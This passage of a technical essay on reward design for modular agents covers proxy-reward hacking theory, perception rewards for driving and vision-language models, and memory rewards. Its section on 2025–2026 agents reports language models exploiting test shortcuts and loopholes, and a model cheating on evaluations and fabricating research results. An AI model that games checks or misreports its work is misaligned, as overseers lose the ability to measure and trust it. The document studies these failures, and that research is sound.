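Skalse and colleagues consider any environment with finitely many states and actions, any two Markov rewards, and all policies, including random ones. They prove that an unhackable proxy either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Random choice lets these frequencies vary by small amounts in every direction, so if the two rewards weight them differently, some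 small change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, which makes the proxy hackable. The result still holds when considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward always exists.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The robot would have to stop cleaning the kitchen to get from the policy worth 1.9 to the one worth 1, and the proxy doesn't reward it for stopping. It would have an incentive to stop, though, if cleaning the kitchen took time that it could spend in the attic.

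### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this competition for resources. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

The paper's illustration has four attributes and concerns websites that recommend content, but the kitchen example needs only two. The dishes and the floor each get a score, and the owner cares about the sum. The robot's time is limited, so the squares of the two scores can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only the dishes.

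| Dishes (the proxy) | Floor (omitted) | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The proxy rises in every row. The owner gains at first, because the dishes needed attention, and then loses. As the dishes gain their last 0.4 points, the floor loses 2.8 points, and the owner ends up worse off than before the robot started.

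Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. In the table that value is 0, which limits the damage, but in general the damage can be much worse, such as a flooded floor instead of a dirty one. They also prove that the person's utility drops below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, whatever algorithm the agent uses. The main condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each further gain on one attribute is worth less or requires a larger sacrifice of the others.

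They also show two ways to avoid this problem. If the agent cannot change the omitted attributes, and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the designer can keep revising the proxy. At the top of the table, a little effort adds over three times as much when spent on the dishes as on the floor, so dishes are the right thing to reward. This advantage disappears when both scores reach about 7.1, where the owner's total peaks at 14.1. The designer should stop or change the reward at that point. This works only if the robot avoids wasting resources and changes the kitchen slowly enough for the designer to react.

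### Proxies that fit ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in behaviour they already know, rather than because they have proved anything about it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this habit. It starts with a base policy, such as normal human driving, and requires only that the proxy and the true reward correlate across the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Under the *Correlated Proxies* definition, a robot that ends at 10 in the table has hacked its reward if it began at 12.4, but not if it began at 9.

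One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. With human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a ramp, so their behaviour gave no evidence that doing so could raise average speed while making journeys longer.

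Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

$$\frac{\Delta_{true}}{\sigma_{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{proxy}}{\sigma_{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's, each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has drifted from the old one. For example, suppose the new policy does only things that together took up half of the base policy's time, and does them in the same proportions as before. Then χ² is 1. If those things took up only a fifth of the base policy's time, χ² is 4. The theorem assumes that the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes did.

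Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the gain on the proxy no longer guarantees a gain in the true reward.

An obvious remedy is to penalise drift from the base policy during training. In the traffic simulator, this brought the true reward to −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy and close to the −930 reached by training on the true reward itself. The penalty has to cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, each slightly smaller dose of insulin looked harmless, but together they took patients far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty strength for each method, which they could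 find because a simulator computes the true reward. A designer with only the proxy would have to rely more on the theory.

### Ten proxies at once

A local reward is almost always a proxy, because it scores one module's work and leaves out what the other modules need from it, as the labeller's accuracy score did. The exception is a reward computed from the global one, such as the difference reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts that can't cover every situation, and argues that designers should plan for what a reward leaves out because perfect specification is "routinely not possible".

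All three formal results apply to parts of an agent. If the labeller can choose its labels at random, and the rest of the robot counts as its environment, a local reward is perfectly safe only if it ranks the labeller's policies in the same order as the global reward does. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that a reward for one narrow task will always be hackable when used as a proxy for everything people value. Modules also compete for time, battery charge and computing power, so a vision module that looks at each plate ten times to gain a little accuracy takes time from the arm. The designer measures the correlation between a local reward and the global one while the other modules behave as usual, so a change to one of them, such as the softer gripper, can break the correlation.

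Suppose, then, that a robot has ten modules, and that each module's proxy is sound with probability 0.95, meaning that training on it won't make the whole robot worse. If the ten are independent, the chance that they are all sound is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If a single global reward is sound with probability 0.95, each local proxy would have to be sound with probability 0.995 for the proxies together to match it. That could be achievable, because a narrow job may be much easier to score than the work of a whole kitchen. The 0.95 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these probabilities.

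The independence assumption is doubtful as well. If any oversight by the designer that spoils one proxy spoils all ten, the chance that all are sound is 0.95. If no two proxies ever fail together, the chance that one fails is 10 × 0.05, which leaves a 0.50 chance that all are sound. The average number of unsound proxies is 0.5 in both cases. Shared errors make a flawless robot more likely, but when something goes wrong, several modules fail at once and the cause is harder to find.

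A little evidence suggests that reward models for language models share errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs of answers, one sound and one written to exploit the scorer. On average, they scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. But on one kind of exploit, which removes expressions of uncertainty, a model from one family chose correctly only 21% of the time and a model from another family 40%, both worse than guessing. These models all do the same job, so they are more likely to share errors than a vision reward and a grip reward are. Still, a designer who writes ten rewards based on the same mistaken assumption about the kitchen could repeat that error in all of them.

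The arithmetic also treats every proxy as equally dangerous, but a narrow module has far fewer ways to exploit its reward than a whole agent does. Everitt and colleagues formalize part of this difference. An agent has an incentive to bring about an outcome only if its actions can cause that outcome and the outcome would raise its reward. A labeller that trains on stored photographs and outputs only "glass" or "steel" can't hide pans or reach the scoring program. If its labels really have no causal path to the scoring process, it has no incentive to tamper with that process, however capable it becomes.

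This is a good reason to expect less tampering and fewer elaborate exploits, but it doesn't address what the reward leaves out. Labeller A broke three glasses without exploiting anything, because it was better at the job its reward described. The protection also weakens if the labeller keeps learning inside the robot. Its labels then affect which objects the arm picks up next, so a labeller rewarded for accuracy could learn to give labels that make the arm keep picking up easy objects. Agents have also gamed rewards based on camera images, robot rewards that add up many terms, and rewards for single steps of reasoning, all of which later sections cover.

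### What general agents did in 2025 and 2026

Most recent evidence of specification gaming comes from language-model agents that write code and use software tools. These are whole agents that can take a wide range of actions. Researchers usually test them after training, so the score they exploit may not be the reward they were trained on.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on multi-step tasks that each offered an honest solution and a shortcut. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. This fits the view that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, but the two models' entire later training differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.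 Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model with a measured rate of 0% could have a true rate of a few per cent. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions.

Closing the loopholes reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success did not fall. This supports the argument for narrow modules, because restricting what the agents could access reduced gaming.

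An agent can also find a loophole through practice. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Three models often needed several games to discover a loophole, but almost always used it again after the first time. Two other models never exploited it in this set-up. Such results depend heavily on the task and on what counts as an exploit, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different studies or treating them as evidence of a general effect of scale.

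Gaming can also make it hard to tell how capable an agent is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) presents as the company's new flagship. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long people need for the task. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, and detected more of it in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

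METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest.

OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and disclosed such behaviour, and that the model did it fairly openly. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

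## Perception: rewarding accuracy or usefulness

A designer can reward the kitchen robot's vision module for describing the kitchen correctly or for helping the robot clean it. The first reward ignores how the robot will use the description. The second takes that use into account, but it can also favor incorrect descriptions. Most of the evidence on the first problem comes from self-driving cars, while the best-known statement of the second is a thought experiment about a spider.

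### What a mistake costs

Silver and colleagues point out that how harmful it is for an animal to misclassify a crocodile depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming, and on whether it would then fight or flee. A reward for accuracy penalizes the mistake equally in all these cases.

Suppose an animal sees a shape in the river that is either a crocodile or a log. Avoiding a log costs it a detour, worth 1 point. Ignoring a crocodile costs 999 points in the water but only 4 on the bank, where the animal can run. If p is the probability that the shape is a crocodile, the detour is worthwhile when

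$$p \times C_{miss} > (1-p) \times 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{1 + C_{miss}}$$

The swimmer should turn back if the chance that a shape is a crocodile is above 1 in 1,000, and the walker if it is above 1 in 5. At 5%, the swimmer should turn back and the walker should keep going. A classifier that maximises accuracy labels the shape a log in both cases, because that is right 95% of the time.

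The problem arises partly because the classifier has to give a label. If it reports a probability instead, such as 5%, the policy can weigh the consequences of each possible error, and the same report is useful for both the swimmer and the walker. Designers can reward accurate probabilities, for example by scoring the module on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Its average score is then highest when it reports the true chances. Rewarding accuracy therefore works better in the crocodile case than the example suggests.

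The logarithmic score doesn't specify what the module should be accurate about. It rewards telling oaks from beeches as much as telling crocodiles from logs, and a module of limited size may not learn to do both. Silver and colleagues note that gathering information also uses resources, such as the energy and time it takes to turn the head and check for a predator.

People seem to economise in this way. *A Hierarchical Modular Architecture for Embodied Cognition* (Ballard, Kit et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which people walked through a virtual scene, picking up litter and avoiding obstacles. The litter and obstacles differed only in colour, but people looked at the centre of an object when they meant to pick it up and at its edges when they meant to avoid it. The scene also contained distractions, such as an upside-down cow, which people looked at while they waited to start but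 almost completely ignored once they were walking. Scoring them on how fully they described the scene would have penalised them for ignoring these distractions.

### Detection scores and driving

Researchers can score a car's vision on labelled images and, separately, count how often the car crashes. In an early comparison, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car directly from camera images, with no separate vision module. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed. This is slightly different from testing perception scores, though the study is sometimes taken as evidence about them.

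Among the better half of the networks, the correlation had a strength of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. One large mistake in a turn is enough to cause a crash but barely changes the average error. The correlation strengthened to 0.77 when the test included images from cameras facing left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course. Much of the weakness therefore came from testing accuracy in the wrong situations.

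Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, did study vision modules, in this case detectors that report the positions of nearby objects. They trained a planner, a network that forecasts where the car will go next. They gave it first the true objects and then the detected ones, and measured how much its forecast changed:

$$PKL = \sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(\,p(x_t \mid \text{true objects}) \;\|\; p(x_t \mid \text{detected objects})\,\big)$$

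Here x_t is the car's position at time t, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Missing a distant parked car hardly changes the forecast, while a phantom car just ahead changes it a lot. The researchers asked people online to judge scenes chosen because PKL and a standard detection score disagreed about which errors were more dangerous. People sided with PKL 79% of the time, though some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task. The study did not test whether detectors with a better PKL produce better driving. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that scores of this type are comparable only when they come from the same planner, which is the same problem as with the softer gripper.

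Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*. They gave a simulated car the true positions of all objects, added errors by hand, and let it drive. The standard accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP).

| Error added | Detection accuracy (mAP) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.928 |
| Detections arrive half a second late | 100 | 0.898 |
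| Objects turned by 45° | 100 | 0.654 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 83.2 | 0.935 |

In the third row, driving becomes much worse while measured accuracy stays perfect, because this version of mAP accounts for where an object is but not which way it faces. The last two rows have almost the same accuracy, but their errors have opposite effects.

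The last row also shows a risk of rewarding usefulness. When the detections placed nearby cars too close, the simulated car drove slightly better than it did with perfect detections, because its collision-risk scores improved. This driving score would therefore reward a detector for misplacing cars. The gain is tiny, and a designer could probably get the same caution by widening the planner's safety margin, without making the detector less accurate.

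Other recent work on driving suggests that better perception usually helps, but how much depends on the rest of the driving system. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) improved three published detectors and connected them to two planners. One planner succeeded more often with each of the three improved detectors, and the other with only two of them. Even with the true objects as input, the second planner succeeded in 56.8% of the test events, compared with 89.7% for the first, so its own decisions seriously limited its performance. *Closing the Loop* (2025) studied modules that forecast the movements of other road users. More accurate forecasts did not always improve the driving, and some smaller, less accurate modules did as well as larger ones or better.

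A better score can remove much of the mismatch. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods. The distance between a planned path and the recorded one had no significant correlation with driving quality in a simulator, while a score that counts safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with it. Both scores measure the car's plans rather than its vision, and eight methods is a small sample.

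### Being right about what affects returns

The same mismatch affects modules that predict the future. An agent can use a transition model to test actions before taking them, and engineers normally train the model to predict the next observation as accurately as possible. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that better predictions did not reliably come with better control in simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They also deliberately altered a trained model and found changes that left its predictive score high but made the agent that planned with it perform much worse. This can happen because a model can be accurate on average but wrong in the few situations where the pole is about to fall.

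One answer is to demand accuracy only about things that affect the return. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) give this idea an exact form in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to every state. The Bellman update gives the value of state s as the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

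$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,R + \gamma\, v(S') \mid s\,]$$

Given a set of policies and a set of value functions, a model is value equivalent to the real environment if the two give the same result for every policy and value function in those sets.

Such a model can be wrong about everything else. Suppose the robot puts a glass on the rack, and half the time it ends up clean and intact, worth 10, and half the time it breaks, worth 0. A model that predicts the glass will always be slightly dirty, worth 5, gives the correct expected value. It is value equivalent for this policy and this value function, although the outcome it predicts never happens. Suppose the owner also has a toddler, so the robot needs a second value function for safety, which assigns 0 to any unbroken glass and −100 to broken glass on the floor. The true expected value is then −50 but the model gives 0, so it is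 not value equivalent for the larger set of value functions.

Grimm and colleagues prove the general version of this. As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. In their experiments, models too small to represent the whole environment led to better decisions when trained for value equivalence than when trained for accurate prediction. MuZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games, follows the same principle. Its model is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not the next image.

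For a robot with one job, then, usefulness is a good standard for perception, and most errors are harmless. A general agent has many jobs, including some its designers haven't thought of yet, and fewer errors remain harmless with each new job. This favours accuracy for a general agent's vision module, even though accuracy is the worse choice for almost any single task.

### Learning not to see the spider

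Driving scores slightly rewarded a detector for misplacing a car. Steven Byrnes describes a much more damaging case in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues. He imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns by a single rule. When something bad happens, every connection changes to make that outcome less likely in similar situations. Ned goes camping in the outback, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The rule makes camping less appealing, as it should. But it also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify that moving black shape as a spider.

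In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if the part of the brain that sees were rewarded for pleasant experiences, it would learn not to recognise lions, and then a lion would eat you. The argument has a gap, because being eaten is also a bad experience and should count against failing to recognise the lion.

Whether Ned stops recognising spiders depends on where his reward comes from. Suppose that when he recognises a spider, he loses 1 point from the fright but steps away in time. If he doesn't recognise it, he has a one in five chance of being bitten and losing 50 points.

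| What the reward counts | Ned sees the spider | Ned doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fright | −1 | 0 |
| The fright and the bite | −1 | −10 on average |

In the first row, the reward depends on what Ned perceives, so the easiest way to improve it is to stop seeing. A robot that gives itself −1 for every dirty plate it detects has the same incentive, and its vision module will learn to overlook dirt. In the second row, the bite doesn't depend on what Ned believes, and he does better by seeing. The same is true of a robot scored by a human inspector. Silver and colleagues place the reward in the environment, so the pure form of the argument doesn't apply to the agent they describe.

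Byrnes's own account of the brain weakens the argument in a similar way. He says that the brainstem and hypothalamus calculate the reward signals and do almost no learning. If these fixed circuits detect the spider on their own, Ned can't silence the alarm by retraining his visual cortex. He could still silence it by keeping his eyes shut, since the circuits would then receive no image.

The bite also has to come often enough for Ned to learn from it. Suppose only one unseen spider in 10,000 bites, but Ned loses 100,000 points when it does. He still loses an average of 10 points for each spider he doesn't see, so a learner with perfect knowledge would keep looking. But a learner that relies on experience will probably ignore thousands of spiders before the first bite, avoiding a fright each time. This makes rewards based on results particularly risky for training a module to notice rare dangers.

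### A part of the agent that reward doesn't train

Byrnes takes his remedy from Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Demski argues that learning to act depends on learning to predict. A predictor can correct itself by comparing its predictions with what happens. But a bad result, like the inspector's 4 out of 10, doesn't show which action to change, so the learner needs predictions to work that out. The agent therefore seems to need an "incorruptible" layer that learns only to predict and an acting layer that learns from the first layer's estimates. If the reward could also change the predictions, it would spoil the information the acting layer needs.

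Demski finds this arrangement unsatisfying, and he describes this part of his essay as conjecture. A predictor has limited computing power and has to use it on what matters, but what matters depends on the agent's goals, which the arrangement prevents from influencing the predictor. A perfectly protected predictor might use its computing power to predict the flicker of the kitchen light, even if the flicker is irrelevant to those goals.

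The line between the two parts is also hard to draw. In Alexander's example, you notice a big yellowish blob in the corner of your eye and have to turn your head to find out whether it is a lion. Turning your head is an action, which reward can train, and it determines what your visual system sees. Alexander suggests that people who dread opening their budgeting program when they are behind on their taxes have learned not to look. Sealing off the vision module from reward does not prevent this, because reward can still train where the agent points its camera.

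As a possible compromise, Byrnes mentions that some of the brain's higher visual areas seem to have their own reward for finding and attending to important things, whether good or bad. In the kitchen, the camera controller could earn a point for finding anything that greatly raises or lowers the expected return. Finding a broken glass would then earn as much as finding a clean one, so the reward would not teach the controller to avoid bad news. Prediction errors alone would train the module that identifies the object.

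### What prediction adds to reward

Experiments with game-playing agents support the case for prediction because their feedback is sparse, a more ordinary problem than corruption. The game sets the agent's score, so the agent can't raise it by failing to see an enemy. But the score changes rarely and carries very little information about the picture. Engineers therefore add auxiliary losses, which are extra training objectives that share the agent's network and improve its view of the world.

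*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent called UNREAL. While it learned to play in three-dimensional mazes, the same network also learned to predict whether a reward was about to arrive, and how to make parts of the screen change as much as possible. On average it reached 87% of expert human performance, compared with 54% for the same kind of agent without the extra tasks, and it learned about ten times faster. Only the game's score guided UNREAL's behaviour. It learned how to change the screen from recordings of its ordinary play and never acted on the reward for doing so, which seems easy to game, for instance by spinning on the spot.

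EfficientZero, from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), adds a self-supervised loss to MuZero. The loss trains the model to predict its next internal state, matching the state it computes from the image that follows each move. With two hours of play per game, EfficientZero exceeded the average human score, and removing this loss cut its mean score by more than half. This result qualifies the case for value equivalence. Predicting only rewards and values may be enough with unlimited practice, but two hours of play contains too few rewards to learn from.

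Later results go further in the same direction. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent Dreamer depends mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on the training signals from rewards and values. Reconstruction treats every pixel alike, including pixels that don't affect the return.

Driving networks also benefit from extra objectives. *PRIX* (2025) scored 70.4 on a driving test when its network learned only to plan a path, and each added loss for detecting objects, classifying them or labelling regions of the image raised the score. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls these extra tasks a main reason modern systems work, and proposes keeping them only if they improve the final plan.

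The content of the extra objective matters. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained planners to make their internal description of a scene resemble that of a large vision model, which they used only during training. This raised the scores of three planners by 5.4, 7.4 and 10.9 points out of 100. When they instead used a vision model with random parameters, the scores of the two planners they tested fell by 1.6 and 1.7 points, so the benefit came from what the vision model had learned.

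They also tested whether the usual labelled perception tasks were still necessary. With five different vision models as targets, one planner scored between 88.8 and 89.3 with the labelled tasks and between 86.4 and 89.1 without them. The labels mainly made up for a poor choice of vision model. Their best planner, which scored 92.3, used no labelled perception tasks. These planners learn from recorded drives instead of rewards, so the results don't show how much a reward-trained driver would gain. But they suggest that a description of the world learned for general purposes can be very useful for a specific task.

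Silver and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, because they allow that an agent may maximise its reward indirectly, through subgoals such as learning a good representation or a model. The wider dispute includes whether an agent with so many training signals still counts as evidence that one reward is enough.

### Rewarding a language model for looking

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and since 2025 researchers have tried rewarding them explicitly for perception. The simplest rewards are for accuracy. *Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for locating objects, counting them and reading text. For locating an object, the reward is the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If each box covers 100 squares and they share 80, the total area is 120 and the reward is 0.67. The training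 improved results by 17.9% on a counting test and by 4.2% on a test of finding the object a phrase describes. Making the model write out its reasoning first did not consistently help, which suggests that perception and reasoning need different training.

Models can exploit even a reward this close to the truth. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the standard detection score as a reward and found that their model drew many redundant boxes. An extra box might match an object, and it lowered the score very little if it didn't. They fixed this by reducing the reward when the model drew more boxes than there were objects.

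For questions that need several steps of reasoning, the usual reward depends only on the final answer. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Perception-R1*, found that this training did not significantly improve the models' perception. They collected the visual facts needed for each problem, such as the length of a marked side in a diagram, and had another language model check whether the answer stated them correctly. The model being trained was rewarded for stating these facts correctly as well as for its final answer. It did well on several tests of visual reasoning after training on only 1,442 problems. The method requires a person or a stronger model to decide in advance which facts in each picture are relevant.

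Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoid the list in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, known as PAPO. They had found that about two thirds of the errors of a model trained on final answers were errors of perception. PAPO hides parts of the picture and measures how much the model's probabilities change:

$$D_{KL}\big(\,\pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, picture}) \;\|\; \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, masked picture})\,\big)$$

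Training rewards correct answers and also increases how much the model's output changes when part of the diagram is hidden. If the model would write the same thing with half the diagram missing, it probably wasn't using the diagram. Overall results improved by 4.4% to 17.5%, depending on the set-up, and perception errors fell by 30.5%.

The models learned to exploit this objective too. When the researchers gave it too much weight, the model pushed the two sets of probabilities very far apart without looking at the picture more carefully, started to write irrelevant text, and gave worse answers. Adding a penalty for erratic output, with and without the mask, prevented this collapse. The objective still measures only how much the model depends on the picture. A model that reads every 7 as a 1 depends on the picture completely, and only the reward for the final answer can correct that error.

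## Memory: rewarding what to keep before its use is known

A designer can score a vision module's label for a plate immediately, because the plate is still in front of the camera. Memory is harder to score because a stored fact may not be useful until later. Suppose the owner mentions that a dinner guest is allergic to nuts. Storing this helps only if the robot later bakes something, the memory module finds the note, and the policy leaves out the almonds.

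In *Exploring the Space of Computational Memory Models*, Derbinsky and Gorski reduce the problem to a sign and two doors. An agent passes a sign that shows A or B, and later earns a reward if it opens the door with the same letter. The designer can make the wait between the sign and the doors as long as she likes.

### What a stored fact is worth

Suppose the wait is 500 steps, which is about half a minute for an agent that acts 15 times a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end of the wait is multiplied by

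$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

A safe cake worth 10 points therefore counts for 0.066 when the robot stores the note, and even that assumes that everything goes well. If there is a 50% chance that the robot bakes at all, an 80% chance that the memory module finds the note and a 50% chance that the policy acts on it, the note is worth

$$10 \times 0.0066 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.013$$

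A robot that earns 0.1 for wiping a patch of counter does better by continuing to wipe than by spending a step on the note. If an engineer then improves the policy so that it always acts on the notes it receives, the value of the note doubles, although the memory module has stored the same words.

A higher discount factor preserves more of the cake's value, 37% at 0.998 and all of it at 1. At 1, however, everything else the robot earns while it waits also counts in full. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) show in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* that when these unrelated rewards vary a lot, the useful part of the training signal shrinks in proportion to their variance.

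### Four rewards for the memory module

A local reward could avoid the wait by scoring the memory module on something measurable now, such as recall accuracy, compression, retrieval frequency or novelty. But rewarding any of these can make the robot lose the note about nuts.

If the module earns a point whenever it correctly recalls something it has stored, the safest thing to store is the position of the oven, which never moves. If the designer instead tests it on everything the robot has seen, remembering the allergy earns no more than remembering any one of thousands of tiles, spoons and shadows, so the reward doesn't favor keeping the allergy when space is limited.

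A reward for compression favours the note "guest for dinner" over "guest for dinner, allergic to nuts" because it is shorter, even though it leaves out the most important detail, the allergy.

Rewarding the module each time the robot retrieves a note would favour the location of the salt, which the robot looks up twenty times a day, over the allergy, which it may need once. Retrieving a note also doesn't mean that the note helped. *MemHarness* (2026) describes a language-model agent that learns to adapt or reject the memories it retrieves. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, it rejected 56% of them on average. Attaching the situation in which each memory arose raised success from 73.0% to 75.6% on WebShop and from 80.0% to 85.2% on another task, ALFWorld. But attaching a randomly chosen situation gave 84.3% on ALFWorld, so most of that gain may not depend on the situation being the correct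 one.

Rewarding novelty would help the robot remember the allergy, which was news, but it would also reward remembering the shape of every splash of sauce on the floor, since each one is new. It could also fail to reward a necessary update to the robot's notes, such as when the owner moves the whisk back to its old drawer, because nothing about the drawer is new.

### Learning to remember by predicting

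An older approach trains memory mainly by prediction, as the self-supervised losses for vision do. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes MERLIN, a DeepMind agent with two main parts, a predictor and a policy. The predictor compresses each observation from about 10,000 numbers to about 100 and stores the result in memory. It learns by reconstructing the observation from the compressed version and by forecasting the next compressed version before the next observation arrives. The policy can read the memory but not write to it, and is the only part that learns by trial and error from reward.

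The researchers compared MERLIN with an agent that had a similar memory but learned what to store from reward alone. MERLIN's training could trace a result back through only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds. Yet in its longest task, which lasted six minutes, MERLIN explored three mazes and found its way back to a hidden platform in each, because its predictor got feedback on each memory entry when it was stored. The reward-trained agent did not learn the card game of matching pairs, even when training could trace rewards back through the whole game, so a longer window isn't always enough. On a few other tasks, a window ten times as long helped the reward-trained agent, but it still did worse than MERLIN, even after much more training.

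One test closely resembles the nut allergy. The agent collected apples in a maze where it could also see two objects that had no value at the time. It then collected more apples elsewhere. Finally, it returned to the maze, saw a copy of one of the objects in a glass box, and had one chance to choose the room that contained that object. MERLIN learned to choose the correct room, while the reward-trained agents chose at random.

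Reward still influenced what MERLIN stored, but as something to predict. The researchers also trained the compressed version to predict the return, so that it would keep what matters for the task. With too little weight on this prediction, the stored information became insensitive to reward, and with too much, it became insensitive to the agent's other inputs. Performance fell sharply in both cases.

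The researchers also blocked the policy's gradients from reaching the predictor, but found that this wasn't necessary. So the experiment is better evidence for training memory by prediction than for isolating it from reward.

### Sending credit back to the remembered moment

Training an agent to predict can make its memory useful, but it doesn't teach the agent to seek out information. Hung and colleagues separated the two problems with a pair of tasks. In the easier one, an agent faces a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds, and then has to pick the same colour out of four. An agent that learned to reconstruct its observations solved this task with a discount factor of only 0.96. It needed roughly as many attempts to learn the task with a 60-second wait as with none.

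In the harder task, the square is somewhere in a two-room maze, so the agent has to look for it, and it gets no reward for looking. When the apples were also worth nothing, the same agent could learn the task with a discount factor close to 1. When each apple was worth five points, the total from apples had a standard deviation of about 25 points, and none of the ordinary agents learned to look for the square.

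The researchers' solution, Temporal Value Transport, pays the agent at the moment it formed the memory. Whenever the agent reads strongly from its memory, the algorithm takes the agent's estimate of its future return and adds part of it to the reward at the earlier step:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_t\, \hat V_{t'+1}$$

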